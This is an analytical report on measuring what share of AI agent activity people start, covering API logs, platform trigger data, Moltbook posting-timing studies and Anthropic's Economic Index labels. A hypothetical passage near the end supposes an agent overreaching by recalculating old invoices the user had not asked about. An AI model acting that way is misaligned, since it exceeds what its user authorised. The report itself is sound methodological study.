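Anthropic has no reliable way of knowing what share of the activity on its public API humans start. Each request to a model is separate, and the customer's software resends the whole conversation every time. As Wang and colleagues explain, the request carries no session identifier and may arrive through a proxy that hides where it came from. An analyst who sees 50 calls from one customer can't be sure whether they belong to one scheduled job, to 50 people asking one question each, or to a main agent and its helpers. Without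 a way to group calls into runs, the analyst can't count the runs or calculate the share that people started.

Reconstructing the links is possible in some settings. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the sessions in their data, but they had two hours of traffic from one known product. Anthropic's API serves thousands of customers whose agents Anthropic did not design. Subagents complicate even a successful reconstruction, because each has its own session that may share the parent's context.

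In Claude Code, by contrast, Anthropic can follow a session from beginning to end, but its June study left out non-interactive use, in which a script or an automated software pipeline calls the agent and nobody is present in the conversation. Anthropic calls this share of use substantial but gives no number, and names measuring it as a priority for future work.

Scheduled runs are the worst part of the data to leave out when measuring who starts the work. Without the six scheduled runs, the invented day has 20 runs, all started by the developer, and 300 actions, all traceable to her prompts. The human share is 100 per cent by either count, and it would stay there if she moved half of her daily requests onto a schedule. The interactive data would only show her using Claude Code less.

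A person can start a non-interactive run, for example by launching a script by hand and waiting for the result. If non-interactive use makes up a share *s* of all actions, and people launch a fraction *f* of it directly, then the human-started share is 1 − *s*(1 − *f*). With *s* at 40 per cent, that share could be anything from 60 to 100 per cent, depending on *f*. Anthropic's product documentation page *Run Claude Code programmatically* announced that from 15 June 2026 non-interactive use on subscription plans would draw on a separate monthly credit. Metering it separately would give Anthropic part of what it needs to work out *s*, at least for subscribers, but billing records wouldn't show *f*.

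### Figures from platforms that record the trigger

A few sources from 2026 count automated starts, and the best is the Ant Group study. Zheng and colleagues examined 1.42 million tasks, including coding, data analysis, office work and automated operations. Users triggered 64 per cent of the tasks and automated activation triggered 36 per cent.

Much of the automated work consisted of small, frequent tasks. Among automated tasks that recurred, 88 per cent belonged to groups that typically repeated at least every half hour. The median automated task was active for under eight seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the median task started by a user. As in the invented heartbeat example, users could greatly reduce the automated share of tasks by having agents check things hourly instead of every few minutes, though the agents would do only slightly less work.

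Counting requests to the model instead of tasks makes the human share larger. The average task took about eight requests, but 90 per cent of automated tasks took five or fewer, and 99 per cent took 16 or fewer. Unless the remaining 1 per cent were enormous, automated tasks can't have made much more than a fifth of the requests, so users' tasks would account for roughly three-quarters or more. Users started most of the long work at Ant Group, unlike in the invented day, where the scheduled runs were the long ones and switching from runs to actions cut the human share. The top 5 per cent of sessions by size made 56 per cent of all requests, and 80 per cent of those requests came from sessions that contained only user-triggered tasks. Sampling by action would therefore overweight human-started work on this platform.

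Even a recorded trigger may not show whether a human started the task. In chains of tasks, user-triggered tasks typically began about a second after the previous task ended, faster than most people can read a result and type a reply. Users may have queued messages in advance, or the platform may record some automatic follow-on tasks as user-triggered.

GitHub, the software-hosting service, has a very different mix. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collected 635,886 sessions of GitHub's cloud agent, each a single run, on public projects between May 2025 and September 2026. About 87 per cent started from a comment or review on proposed code, a typed prompt or an assigned issue (a reported bug or request). Failed automated workflows started 1.9 per cent, and security, quality or coverage alerts started 0.3 per cent. Scheduled workflows fall within a remaining 0.1 per cent.

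The other 10.8 per cent came through GitHub's API, its chat product or connected services such as Slack. People surely started some of these sessions and programs started others, so the human share could be anywhere from about 87 to 98 per cent. It could be lower if programs wrote some of the comments or assigned some of the issues. The measured share also depends on what GitHub logs as a session. For two weeks in late 2025, requests for automated code review made up 65 per cent of new sessions and then almost vanished, apparently because GitHub had only briefly recorded them as agent sessions.

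GitHub built this agent to take on work that developers assign, which largely explains why it so rarely starts on a schedule. The sample also leaves out private projects and agents that run on developers' own machines. And humans can start a high share of runs while accounting for a tiny share of events. The sessions with usable logs averaged 46 tool calls each, so even if a person had started every session, those starts would make up only about 2 per cent of the starts and tool calls combined.

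By contrast, Connic's *State of AI Agents in DACH 2026* (2026) reports that, among its customers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, events trigger 72 per cent of the agents in production and schedules trigger 19 per cent. The caller waits for a reply, as in a chat, for only 9 per cent. Connic sells a platform for running agents and connecting them to outside events, which may raise the share triggered by events, and the report gives no sample size. It also counts agents rather than how often they run, so one that wakes once a day weighs as much as one that wakes every minute. A person can also be behind an event trigger. The most common use was sorting support requests, many of which presumably begin with a customer's message.

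Pan and colleagues found that 92.5 per cent of the 67 deployed agents for which they had an answer serve human users rather than other software. This does not necessarily contradict the point above, because their survey question was about whom an agent works for, not what starts its runs. One team they interviewed had built an agent that helps engineers sort through incidents, and an agent like that could serve a person every time even if an automatic alarm started every run.

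## Can timing reveal whether a human or a schedule started an action?

Ant Group and GitHub record what triggers each run, but an outside observer usually sees only an agent's output and when it appeared. In early 2026 several researchers tried to infer from this timing whether a human or a schedule had started an action. They studied Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026.

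Moltbook became famous within days because its agents seemed to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity. Nobody could tell how much of this the agents had produced unprompted. Anyone with an agent's access key could post as that agent, and an unsecured database exposed about 1.5 million keys. A given post might have come from an agent on a timer, an agent whose owner had told it what to write, or a person posting as the agent.

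### The heartbeat as a clock

Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that keeps an agent running on its owner's machine and wakes it with a periodic heartbeat. To enroll an agent, its owner installed an instruction file that told it to add Moltbook to its heartbeat checklist. When the forum opened, the agent was supposed to visit at most once every four hours, read the feed and decide whether to post.

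Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, while an owner's occasional prompts would make the intervals uneven. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. If the gaps are 3, 5, 4 and 4 hours, the mean is 4 hours, the standard deviation is about 0.7 hours and the coefficient is 0.18. If the gaps are 0.5, 1, 12 and 2.5 hours, the mean is still 4 hours but the coefficient is 1.17.

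Li collected 226,938 posts from the forum's first two weeks and calculated the coefficient for every author with at least five. Comments were left out because agents often write them in reaction to something. Of the 9,838 authors who qualified, Li classified 15.3 per cent as autonomous, with a coefficient below 0.5, and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with a coefficient above 1.0. The remaining 29.9 per cent were ambiguous. Another 46,094 authors, 82 per cent of the total, had posted too little to classify.

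Li concluded from this, and from changes in what agents wrote about, that people had driven most of the viral episodes. None of the six episodes Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

### What score should an unattended agent get?

Li's cut-offs assume that an agent on a heartbeat posts at nearly every heartbeat. The following calculation, which is not from any of the Moltbook studies, shows how much depends on that assumption.

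Suppose an agent wakes every *T* hours and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next then has mean 1/*p* and variance (1 − *p*)/*p*². The gap in hours is that number times *T*, so its mean is *T*/*p* and its standard deviation is *T*√(1 − *p*)/*p*. Dividing the second by the first gives

coefficient of variation = √(1 − *p*).

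The length of the heartbeat cancels out. The coefficient falls below 0.5 only if 1 − *p* is less than 0.25, so an agent must post at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats to count as autonomous. An agent that reads the feed at each heartbeat and posts half the time scores 0.71, which is ambiguous under Li's scheme, even though no human prompted its posts.

Other kinds of unattended agent have even higher coefficients. If an agent posts in response to outside events that arrive at random and at a steady average rate, the gaps between posts follow an exponential distribution. Its standard deviation equals its mean, so the coefficient is about 1. If an agent publishes *b* posts a few seconds apart at every heartbeat, the coefficient is approximately √(*b* − 1).

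| What happens | Coefficient | Li's category |
|---|---|---|
| Agent posts at every heartbeat | 0 | Autonomous |
| Agent posts at 90% of heartbeats | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| Agent posts at half of heartbeats | 0.71 | Ambiguous |
| Agent posts at 10% of heartbeats | 0.95 | Ambiguous |
| Agent responds to random events | About 1 | On the boundary |
| Agent posts three times in quick succession at every heartbeat | 1.41 | Human-influenced |
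| Agent posts every 4 hours for 20 gaps, then every 30 minutes for 100 | 1.20 | Human-influenced |
| Person prompts a post every day at a random moment between noon and 2 pm | 0.03 | Autonomous |

The second-last row describes a real event. According to Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, Moltbook changed its instructions on 5 February, in the middle of Li's two weeks, so that agents checked in every 30 minutes instead of every few hours. Because of this change, an agent that followed both instructions exactly on time could end up in the human-influenced group.

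Changing the wording of agents' instructions can have a similar effect. Around 1 March, after Li's data end, Moltbook told agents not to post just because some time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48 per cent. If an agent had been posting at 90 per cent of its heartbeats and the new instruction cut that rate by the same proportion, its coefficient would have risen from 0.32 to 0.73, moving it from autonomous to ambiguous even though its owner had done nothing.

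Short posting histories cause errors in the other direction. Five posts give only four gaps, and four random gaps sometimes look even by chance. An author who posts at random moments has a true coefficient of 1, but with four gaps the measured value falls below 0.5 about 13 per cent of the time, or 20 per cent under the other standard formula for the standard deviation. That is close to the 15.3 per cent of authors whom Li classified as autonomous. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole group, because many of the 9,838 authors presumably posted far more than five times, which makes such low values much rarer. But Li doesn't report how many had only a handful of posts.

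In a version of the paper dated five days earlier, Li included authors with as few as three posts and classified 26.5 per cent as autonomous and 36.8 per cent as human-influenced. Three posts give only two gaps, and with two gaps an author who posts at random times scores below 0.5 between 35 and 50 per cent of the time. Li attributes the later fall in the autonomous share to excluding comments and observing for longer. Raising the minimum number of posts probably contributed too.

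The median "autonomous" author also posted 11.3 times a day, but an agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit can post at most six times. Some may have been on the newer half-hourly schedule, and others may have posted several times within a few hours and then stopped. Either way, many of them weren't following the four-hour rhythm that the method was designed to detect.

### Irregular but too fast for a person

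Zerhoudi and colleagues examined a longer period, the 40 days to 9 March, and looked at the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end. They counted posts and comments together and called an agent irregular if its coefficient was 0.7 or more. Ninety-nine of the 100 were irregular. By Li's reasoning, this would suggest that people were interfering with nearly all of them.

The gaps make that hard to believe. The irregular agents had median gaps of under four minutes, and many were under one minute. The most active agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Across the whole group, 26 per cent of the 545,833 gaps lasted less than a second. Zerhoudi and colleagues also found that the gaps clearly didn't fit the exponential pattern that independent responses to random events would produce. There were too many very short and very long gaps, as one would expect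 from programs that work in bursts and then sit idle.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Li left out comments and discarded gaps of under one second, which removes many of the bursts, and the 100 busiest agents are an unusual sample. But the later study shows that automated activity can be extremely irregular, so a high coefficient alone isn't evidence of human involvement.

Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, argues against Li that irregular timing is much weaker evidence of a person than strict regularity is of automation. An agent may act off its normal cycle because another user mentions it, a connected service wakes it, or the forum's rate limits force it to retry. The cycle may also be interrupted because its owner's laptop shuts down or the owner runs out of paid usage. Lewis accepts that strict regularity is good evidence of automation, since nobody is likely to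 post on the exact half hour, day and night, for a week.

Li traces the forum's talk of consciousness to a 28 January post about error correction in several fields. The account that posted it had irregular timing, and Li treats the post as probably a person's doing. The account appears to be an agent called Dominus. Lewis found that on the same night Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, so a program was sending at least some of what it wrote. That doesn't prove that the earlier post was automated, but it makes the irregular timing weak evidence that a person was behind it.

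Very short gaps between actions are good evidence of whether a person or a program performed them, but almost no evidence of what triggered the run. Lewis argues that such timing rules out human puppeteering, which is true if puppeteering means writing each comment by hand. But a person could still have told an agent once to reply to everything in the feed, or started a script. Li describes four accounts that produced about 32 per cent of all comments in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on 5 February, typically commenting on the same post within 12 seconds of one another. Li attributes the accounts to a single human operator running scripts. A program carried out the actions, but if Li is right, a person started the campaign. Sub-second gaps would look the same if a timer had started it.

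### What the shutdown can validate

Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, so the main outside check was an unplanned outage. A security breach forced Moltbook offline for about 44 hours, by Li's estimate, and the site had reset every agent's login when it returned on 3 February. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it returned, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li interprets this as confirmation that the coefficient separates human-operated agents from autonomous ones, because the two groups came back at different speeds.

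That reading doesn't work, because autonomous agents couldn't come back by themselves. Every owner had to log in again by hand, so the first six hours show which owners noticed quickly that the site was back. An owner who checks the forum every hour may write her agent's posts, or she may just enjoy watching it. The result is some evidence that irregular accounts had more attentive owners, who may well prompt more often, but it falls far short of showing that a person prompted a particular post.

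The paper is also inconsistent about this. Li says in one place that regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the outage and log in. Elsewhere, Li says that heartbeat agents needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before human operators did, and uses this to explain why the autonomous share rose to 47.9 per cent between 3 and 6 February. If both patterns count as support for the method, it is hard to see what result after the restart would have counted against it.

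The outage may have produced part of the result. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for ten days, with one 44-hour gap in the middle. Its coefficient is 1.09, so it counts as human-influenced. Li describes discarding gaps of under a second but mentions no adjustment for the outage. If the outage gap stayed in the data, agents that posted before the shutdown and again soon after it would tend to look irregular whoever was operating them, while agents that joined later would not have that gap.

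Li's figures need rechecking. Li dates the outage from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, about 68 hours. But Li also counts 101 comments by the four scripted accounts on 2 February, and Lewis quotes posts from 1 and 2 February, so the forum was evidently working for part of that time. Both versions of the paper give the same figures of 87.7 and 36.9 per cent, although Li changed the classification in between and the irregular share of all authors rose to 54.8 per cent. Using that share would shrink the gap from 51 percentage points to 33, if the 87.7 per cent figure is unchanged under the new classification.

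In another check, Li compared the timing categories with the content of posts, using keywords for promotion, completed tasks and forced talk of being an AI. Li also compared them with the Twitter accounts of the agents' owners, for example whether an account had no followers. Neither comparison showed a significant association. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both.

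Li takes this to mean that timing, content and ownership capture separate aspects of human involvement. That is possible, since an owner can schedule advertisements or prompt a philosophical essay by hand. But in the earlier version, Li reported that content and ownership agreed with timing, and argued that they would not be expected to if the coefficient captured only random variation. By that standard the later result counts against the method, though not decisively, because keyword matching is crude and would miss many differences between prompted and unprompted posts. Li also grouped posts by meaning and found that irregular authors were concentrated in promotional and spam groups. But one of those groups was 118 identical posts, which are at least as likely to come from a script as from a person prompting each one.

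A better check would use agents whose triggers the researchers already know, and Li names such experiments as future work. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes some suitable agents, which its researchers ran on Moltbook for a week. A schedule woke each agent every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions per agent, and every session followed the same seven-step checklist. When server problems or rate limits interrupted the sessions, the researchers restarted them by hand, sometimes at a different frequency. They know when they did this, but nobody could tell from the timestamps alone. Anyone using their data to test Li's method would still have to decide whether a session counts as human-started when a person restarted it but the checklist had already determined what the agent would do.

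## What do usage studies mean by directive and automated use?

Timestamps show when an agent acted but not what anyone had asked it to do. AI companies can learn more because they hold the conversations and can have a model read them. Since early 2025 they have published studies that sort large samples of conversations by what people want from the AI or how people and the AI divide the work. The most detailed series is the Anthropic Economic Index, which reports what share of use is "directive" and what share is "automation". A high share of either doesn't mean that AI systems are acting on their own initiative. A directive conversation begins with an explicit human command, and Anthropic counts it as the most hands-off kind of automation. The label describes how little the person does after the start, not who started the activity.

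### Five patterns in two groups

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), the first paper in the series, sorts conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, into five patterns. It groups the patterns under two terms from labour economics, automation (technology substitutes for human labour) and augmentation (technology makes people more capable).

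| Pattern | Group | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Hands over a whole task and adds little afterwards | Asks Claude to format technical documentation |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Mainly reports what happened when they tried the result | Pastes in an error from a script, then the next error |
| Task iteration | Augmentation | Refines Claude's output over several rounds | Asks for a marketing strategy, then for concrete metrics in it |
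| Learning | Augmentation | Seeks an explanation, not a finished task | Asks how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Has Claude check work they did themselves | Asks whether the logic of a database query is right |

The number of human messages doesn't distinguish augmentation from automation. Asking how sales tax rounding works and reading the answer takes one message and counts as augmentation. Pasting in 12 error messages, one after another, takes 12 messages but counts as automation, because the person is mostly carrying information between Claude and the program.

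Coding agents have since taken over much of that carrying. In the tax repair, the agent ran the tests and read the failures itself, so a job that might once have needed 12 human messages took one request and a few tool calls. The conversation would shift from feedback loop to directive. Both patterns count as automation, so the automation share would stay the same despite the drop in human messages.

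### The same label whoever starts

The developer in that story asked for a repair and later typed a single "no", which is almost certainly directive use by Anthropic's definition. Suppose a schedule sends the same request at two in the morning. If the prompt arrives as a user message, as it does on Redpanda's platform, the transcript would again show someone handing over a complete task and adding nothing. A heartbeat transcript would look much the same, with a standing instruction to keep the shop running well and no reply. All three transcripts fit the directive label, even though the developer typed the request in the first case, scheduled it in the second and chose no particular task in the third. The transcripts with nobody present fit it best, because minimal interaction defines the category.

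In *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) noticed that Utah had unusually high usage per person and a much higher directive score than average. When they investigated, a notable fraction of the state's usage seemed possibly associated with coordinated abuse. If scripts were sending those requests, the directive score was high because few people were typing. Further checks indicated that this activity did not drive the report's results.

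Augmentation is no better a sign of human initiative. If the developer asks Claude what her shop should sell next season, picks one of its suggestions and asks for changes, the conversation counts as task iteration, even though Claude came up with the plan.

Directive use may have grown in 2025 because users entrusted Claude with more autonomy, as Appel and colleagues describe it, but its share would also grow if people made more small requests. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. In that report, Anthropic began rating Claude's autonomy separately from automation, and the two measures can move in opposite directions.

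### How a model assigns the labels

Handa and colleagues used Clio, an Anthropic tool that has Claude answer set questions about conversations and reports only aggregate results. Claude first screened out conversations unrelated to any occupational task. It then read each remaining conversation alongside one-line definitions of five collaboration patterns, wrote two or three sentences of reasoning and named one pattern. The researchers instructed it to pick the most frequent pattern if a conversation mixed several.

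That rule can hide how a conversation began. If the developer hands over the tax repair, gets it back finished and then asks four questions about how the fix works, the most frequent pattern is learning. The conversation would probably count as augmentation, even though Claude did the whole repair alone. The instructions focused on how the human structured requests and engaged with the AI, and didn't cover where the opening message came from or who had proposed the task.

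Claude could also answer "None", and its instructions urged it to do so liberally because only some conversations would allow a judgement. Yet only about 3 per cent of conversations fall outside the two groups in Anthropic's later restatement of these data. Either most conversations were clearer than the researchers expected, or Claude labelled many doubtful ones anyway.

The researchers checked 150 labels by hand and judged 90.7 per cent of them to be the best available. With a sample that small, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The conversations came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, which gave the researchers permission to read them. They acknowledge that such conversations probably differ from ordinary use. The raters assessed labels that Claude had already assigned, and people tend to agree with a plausible label more readily than they would choose it themselves,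 so the figure may overstate the method's accuracy.

The effect of a 9 per cent error rate depends on the direction of the errors. Suppose the true automation share is 45 per cent. If Claude mislabels 9 per cent of automation as augmentation and 9 per cent of augmentation as automation, the measured share is 0.45 × 0.91 + 0.55 × 0.09, or about 46 per cent, because the errors nearly cancel out. If every error labels augmentation as automation, the measured share is 54 per cent. Confusing directive use with feedback loops would change the directive share but not the automation share, because both count as automation.

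Appel and colleagues ran a more informative test by having two models label their August 2025 data. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 49 per cent of conversations as automation, while the older Sonnet 3.7 classified 45 per cent that way. Their report was the first in the series in which automation exceeded augmentation. If Sonnet 3.7 left about as many conversations unclassified as Sonnet 4 did, roughly 4 per cent, its labels would have put augmentation ahead by 51 per cent to 45.

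### The figures from late 2024 to 2026

Since the first study, Anthropic has published five sets of results that bear on the split, though it does not always state the numbers. A report with data from February and March 2025 falls between the first two Claude.ai rows below. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the changes for February 2026 in words and gives the percentages only in its charts. The 53 per cent in the table comes from PPC Land, a marketing news site, and the 44 per cent from The Business Engineer, a newsletter, so both are less certain than the other numbers. Every sample except the one in the last row contains a million conversations or API records.

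| Data from | Product | Augmentation | Automation | Directive | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16–23 December 2024 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | 57%, later restated as 56% | 43%, later restated as 41% | 27% | Handa and colleagues; Anthropic, January 2026 |
| 4–11 August 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro) | 47% | 49% | 39% | Appel and colleagues; Anthropic, January 2026 |
| August 2025 | API | 12% | 77% | Not stated | Appel and colleagues |
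| 13–20 November 2025 | Claude.ai (Free, Pro, Max) | 52% | 45% | 32% | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| 13–20 November 2025 | API | Not stated | About 75% | 64% | Anthropic, January 2026 |
| 5–12 February 2026 | Claude.ai | About 53% | About 44% | Not stated | PPC Land; The Business Engineer |
| 5–12 February 2026 | API | Up slightly | Down sharply | Not stated | Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude chat and Cowork | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Anthropic, 2026 |

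The two versions of the first row probably differ because the original percentages left out unclassified conversations. Later reports include them, so their two shares don't add up to 100%. Anthropic's later charts also date this sample to January 2025, but the paper dates it to a week just before Christmas.

The best-supported change on Claude.ai is the rise in directive use between late 2024 and August 2025. Appel and colleagues found that directive use still rose significantly when the older model did the labelling, and that the rise occurred across a wide range of occupations. The size of the increase is less certain, because automation went up by eight points with the newer labeller but only four with the older one.

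The fall between August and November 2025 is harder to interpret because Anthropic switched labellers again, from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5. The automation share dropped by four points, as much as the two labellers differed in the August test. Anthropic says that labeller effects tend to be modest and suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, encouraged more collaborative use. Directive use dropped by seven points, which is more than the known labeller effect on the automation share, so people may well have changed how they worked. Measuring how much they changed would require labelling both samples with the same model.

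The directive share also depends on who is using the product. Anthropic's March 2026 report found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were less likely to use Claude directively and more likely to iterate. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the gap was 8.7 percentage points. If newcomers went from half of all conversations to four-fifths, the directive share would rise by about 2.6 points (0.3 × 8.7) even if nobody changed their habits. If the gap was about the same size in 2025, a shift toward newcomers could explain some of that year's 12-point rise but not all of it, because replacing every experienced user with a newcomer would add only 8.7 points.

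The finding also counts against Anthropic's hypothesis from a year earlier that automated use might be typical of more experienced users. On Claude.ai, people seem to hand over whole tasks less as they gain experience, although the early adopters who stayed may always have worked that way. But in Claude Code, prompts from people with more expertise set off longer chains of actions. Both results can be true because a person can iterate closely with an agent that does a lot of work between messages. However, anyone who treated both the directive share and actions per prompt as measures of human initiative would reach opposite conclusions about how experience affects it.

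Most of these samples also cover a single week, so their timing can affect the results. Between November 2025 and February 2026, coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of Claude.ai conversations, partly because students in some countries were on holiday, and personal use rose from 35 to 42 per cent. In Anthropic's latest edition, which samples continuously, personal use made up about 35 per cent of conversations on weekdays and just under 50 per cent at weekends.

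The latest edition also defines the categories a little differently. Its example of a feedback loop is someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. This would have been task iteration in the 2025 paper, because the person is refining the output rather than relaying an error. If the labelling changed in line with the example, some conversations moved from augmentation to automation without a change in behaviour. The edition also combines chat with Cowork's agent sessions, so an overall share, had it been published, would not have been comparable with earlier figures.

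### Why the API looks so automated

The API figures show much more delegation than the Claude.ai figures. Businesses probably do delegate more than individuals, because they build Claude into software that sends a request and passes the answer on. But the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because the labeller reads a whole conversation on Claude.ai and only one request and one response on the API, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange.

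Suppose a company's writing app runs on the API and one of its users revises an article over ten rounds. On Claude.ai, that would be one conversation, labelled task iteration. On the API, it could appear as ten records, most of which look like a single instruction that Claude carried out. The labeller classifies each record separately, so it misses the person's continuing involvement. The gap in automated use between the API (77 per cent) and Claude.ai (49 per cent) therefore overstates the difference in how people work.

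Coding agents, by contrast, are overrepresented in the sample. Anthropic reports that Claude Code, which splits coding work into many small API calls, had grown to a large share of the sampled traffic by February 2026. A change in how Claude Code divides its work can therefore change the percentages.

The February results suggest that many of these fragments don't fit the scheme. Automation on the API fell sharply, but augmentation rose only slightly. Since the shares add up to 100 per cent, the share of records that fit neither group must have risen, and it was already 11 per cent in August 2025. PPC Land attributes the fall in automation to a shift in how workflows are classified, which is consistent with these figures. The fall therefore doesn't show that people had taken back control of the work.

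### Regrouping the same data

Researchers who reuse the labels may group them differently. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) analysed 3,364 task-level patterns from the Economic Index and reported 78.7 per cent augmentation and 21.3 per cent automation. It counted feedback loops, 32.5 per cent of the total, as augmentation, and described them as people iteratively refining AI outputs, which is close to Anthropic's definition of task iteration. Grouping feedback loops under automation, as Anthropic does, would raise the automation share to 53.8 per cent and reduce the collaborative share from "nearly four in five" interactions to fewer than half.

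*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), an economic model of automation, gives each task a single mode, according to whether augmentation or automation has the larger share. One task in its data was 48.23 per cent augmentation and 47.87 per cent automation, so it was classed as augmentation. The margin, about a third of a point, is much smaller than the four points by which two of Anthropic's labellers differed on the overall share. Another task was 64.86 per cent directive, with no pattern recorded for the remaining 35.14 per cent. The rule ignores that remainder and classes the task as automation. A single mode per task may be a reasonable simplification for an economic model, but it doesn't show how close each classification was.

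### OpenAI's and Microsoft's schemes

Other companies classify their transcripts differently. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, sorted consumer users' messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" messages seek information or advice, "doing" messages request a finished output such as an email or a piece of code, and "expressing" messages do neither. About 49 per cent of messages were asking, 40 per cent doing and 11 per cent expressing.

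When the shop owner asks ChatGPT which tax rate applies to gift cards, her message counts as "asking", and when she tells it to write the refund email, her message counts as "doing". The distinction resembles Karnofsky's line between tools and agents, because someone who asks still has to decide and act. A rising share of doing would therefore be some evidence that people were handing over tasks to be carried out for them.

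The "doing" label would not show how closely users supervised the result. A single request for an email and a request followed by nine rounds of corrections both consist of doing messages, but Anthropic would call the first directive and the second task iteration. The scheme also can't measure who starts activity, because it samples only user messages and so assumes a human started the exchange. It leaves out anything an agent does after the message, so a request that sets off 100 actions counts the same as a request for a short poem.

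*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, came closer to separating what the user plans from what the AI does. It examined 200,000 conversations from 2024 with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. A model labelled each conversation twice, once for the work activity the user was trying to accomplish and once for the activity the AI performed. When a user asks for help printing a document, for example, the user's goal is to operate office equipment, while the AI's action is to train someone to use it. In about 40 per cent of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

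The printing example shows why that 40 per cent isn't a sign of uninvited AI behaviour. The chatbot did what the user asked, and the two activities differ because the chatbot was teaching and the user was learning. Overreach could also be counted as a match. If an agent recalculated old invoices when the developer had only wanted future bills to be right, both her goal and its action might be classified as processing financial records.

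The scheme is still useful for measuring initiative because it records what the person wanted separately from what the AI did, which neither Anthropic's five patterns nor OpenAI's three categories do. But the model infers the goal from the transcript and always assigns it to the user. If the chatbot suggested a project and the person replied "go ahead", the project would probably be recorded as the user's goal.

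## Who makes the decisions inside a run?

When a chatbot suggests a project and the person replies "go ahead", the person started the conversation but the chatbot supplied the plan. Jennifer Chu-Carroll and Michael Brown, who studied spoken dialogue systems at Bell Labs, separated these two roles in work published in 1997 and 1998. In their terms, whoever determines what the conversation is currently about has the dialogue initiative, and whoever leads in developing the plan has the task initiative.

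Suppose the developer with the online shop tells her agent that she will fix the tax error by rounding the tax on each item, and asks which function does the rounding. If the agent just names the function, she keeps both the dialogue initiative and the task initiative. If it instead replies that her fix won't work because the shop rounds again when it adds up the order, it takes the dialogue initiative by raising a problem she hadn't asked about, but she still decides how to change the plan. If it also proposes rounding only the order total, it takes the task initiative too. Her message started the exchange in all three cases, so counting triggers or prompts doesn't distinguish them.

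### Crediting each decision to the user or to Claude

Anthropic's June 2026 study of interactive Claude Code sessions comes closest to a large-scale measurement of task initiative. A classifier lists all the meaningful decisions in a session and sorts them into planning decisions, about what to do, and execution decisions, about how to do it. It then credits each decision to either the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70 per cent of a session's planning decisions and 20 per cent of its execution decisions.

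Doing the same by hand for the original bug fix might produce this list.

| Decision | Kind | Who settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the tax error | Planning | Developer |
| Look for the same mistake elsewhere | Planning | Agent |
| Correct all three places | Planning | Agent |
| Leave the old invoices alone | Planning | Developer, after the agent asked |
| Treat passing tests as the sign that the job is done | Planning | Agent |
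| Which files to open first | Execution | Agent |
| Start a subagent for the search | Execution | Agent |
| How to rewrite the rounding line | Execution | Agent |

The developer made two of the five planning decisions, or 40 per cent, and none of the execution decisions. If she had instead asked the agent to find every place with the rounding mistake, correct them all, leave old invoices alone and stop once the tests pass, she would have made all five planning decisions, while the agent would have taken much the same actions. The main advantage of attributing decisions is that it captures this difference, which would hardly show up in counts of prompts or actions.

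Claude took about twice as many actions per turn when it made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions as when the user made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions. Part of this link is probably automatic, because Claude makes whatever choices come up while the user is silent, and a longer chain of actions contains more of them. The two groups are also not opposite ends of one scale, since a user who plans everything and leaves all the code to Claude belongs to neither. The average session is closer to that pattern than to either group.

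The 70 per cent figure is an average across sessions, which can differ a lot from the share of all planning decisions that people made. Suppose a user makes the only planning decision in one session and four of the ten in another. The average of 100 and 40 per cent is 70 per cent, but the user made only five of the 11 decisions, or 45 per cent. If Claude makes a larger share of the planning decisions in sessions that have many of them, as seems likely, people made less than 70 per cent of all planning decisions.

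Nobody has a good way to check the attributions. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a strong reference model on the majority of sessions, and that their labels were related to automatically recorded data in the ways it expected. For example, over 90 per cent of the sessions that a classifier labelled as creating or modifying code showed code changes. But such records can't show whose idea a change was, and Anthropic notes that the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth.

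The study leaves out scheduled runs, where the result would depend on whether the standing order counts as the user's decision. When a person tells a heartbeat agent to keep the shop running well, the person makes one very broad planning decision and the agent makes all the narrower ones.

### What counts as one decision?

The measure in Anthropic's post is based on "meaningful" decisions, but the post doesn't define the word. The result depends heavily on how finely the classifier divides a session. In the bug fix, looking for the mistake elsewhere and correcting it there could easily count as one decision. If the classifier merged those two and left out the choice to stop when the tests passed, the developer would have made two of three planning decisions, or 67 per cent instead of 40.

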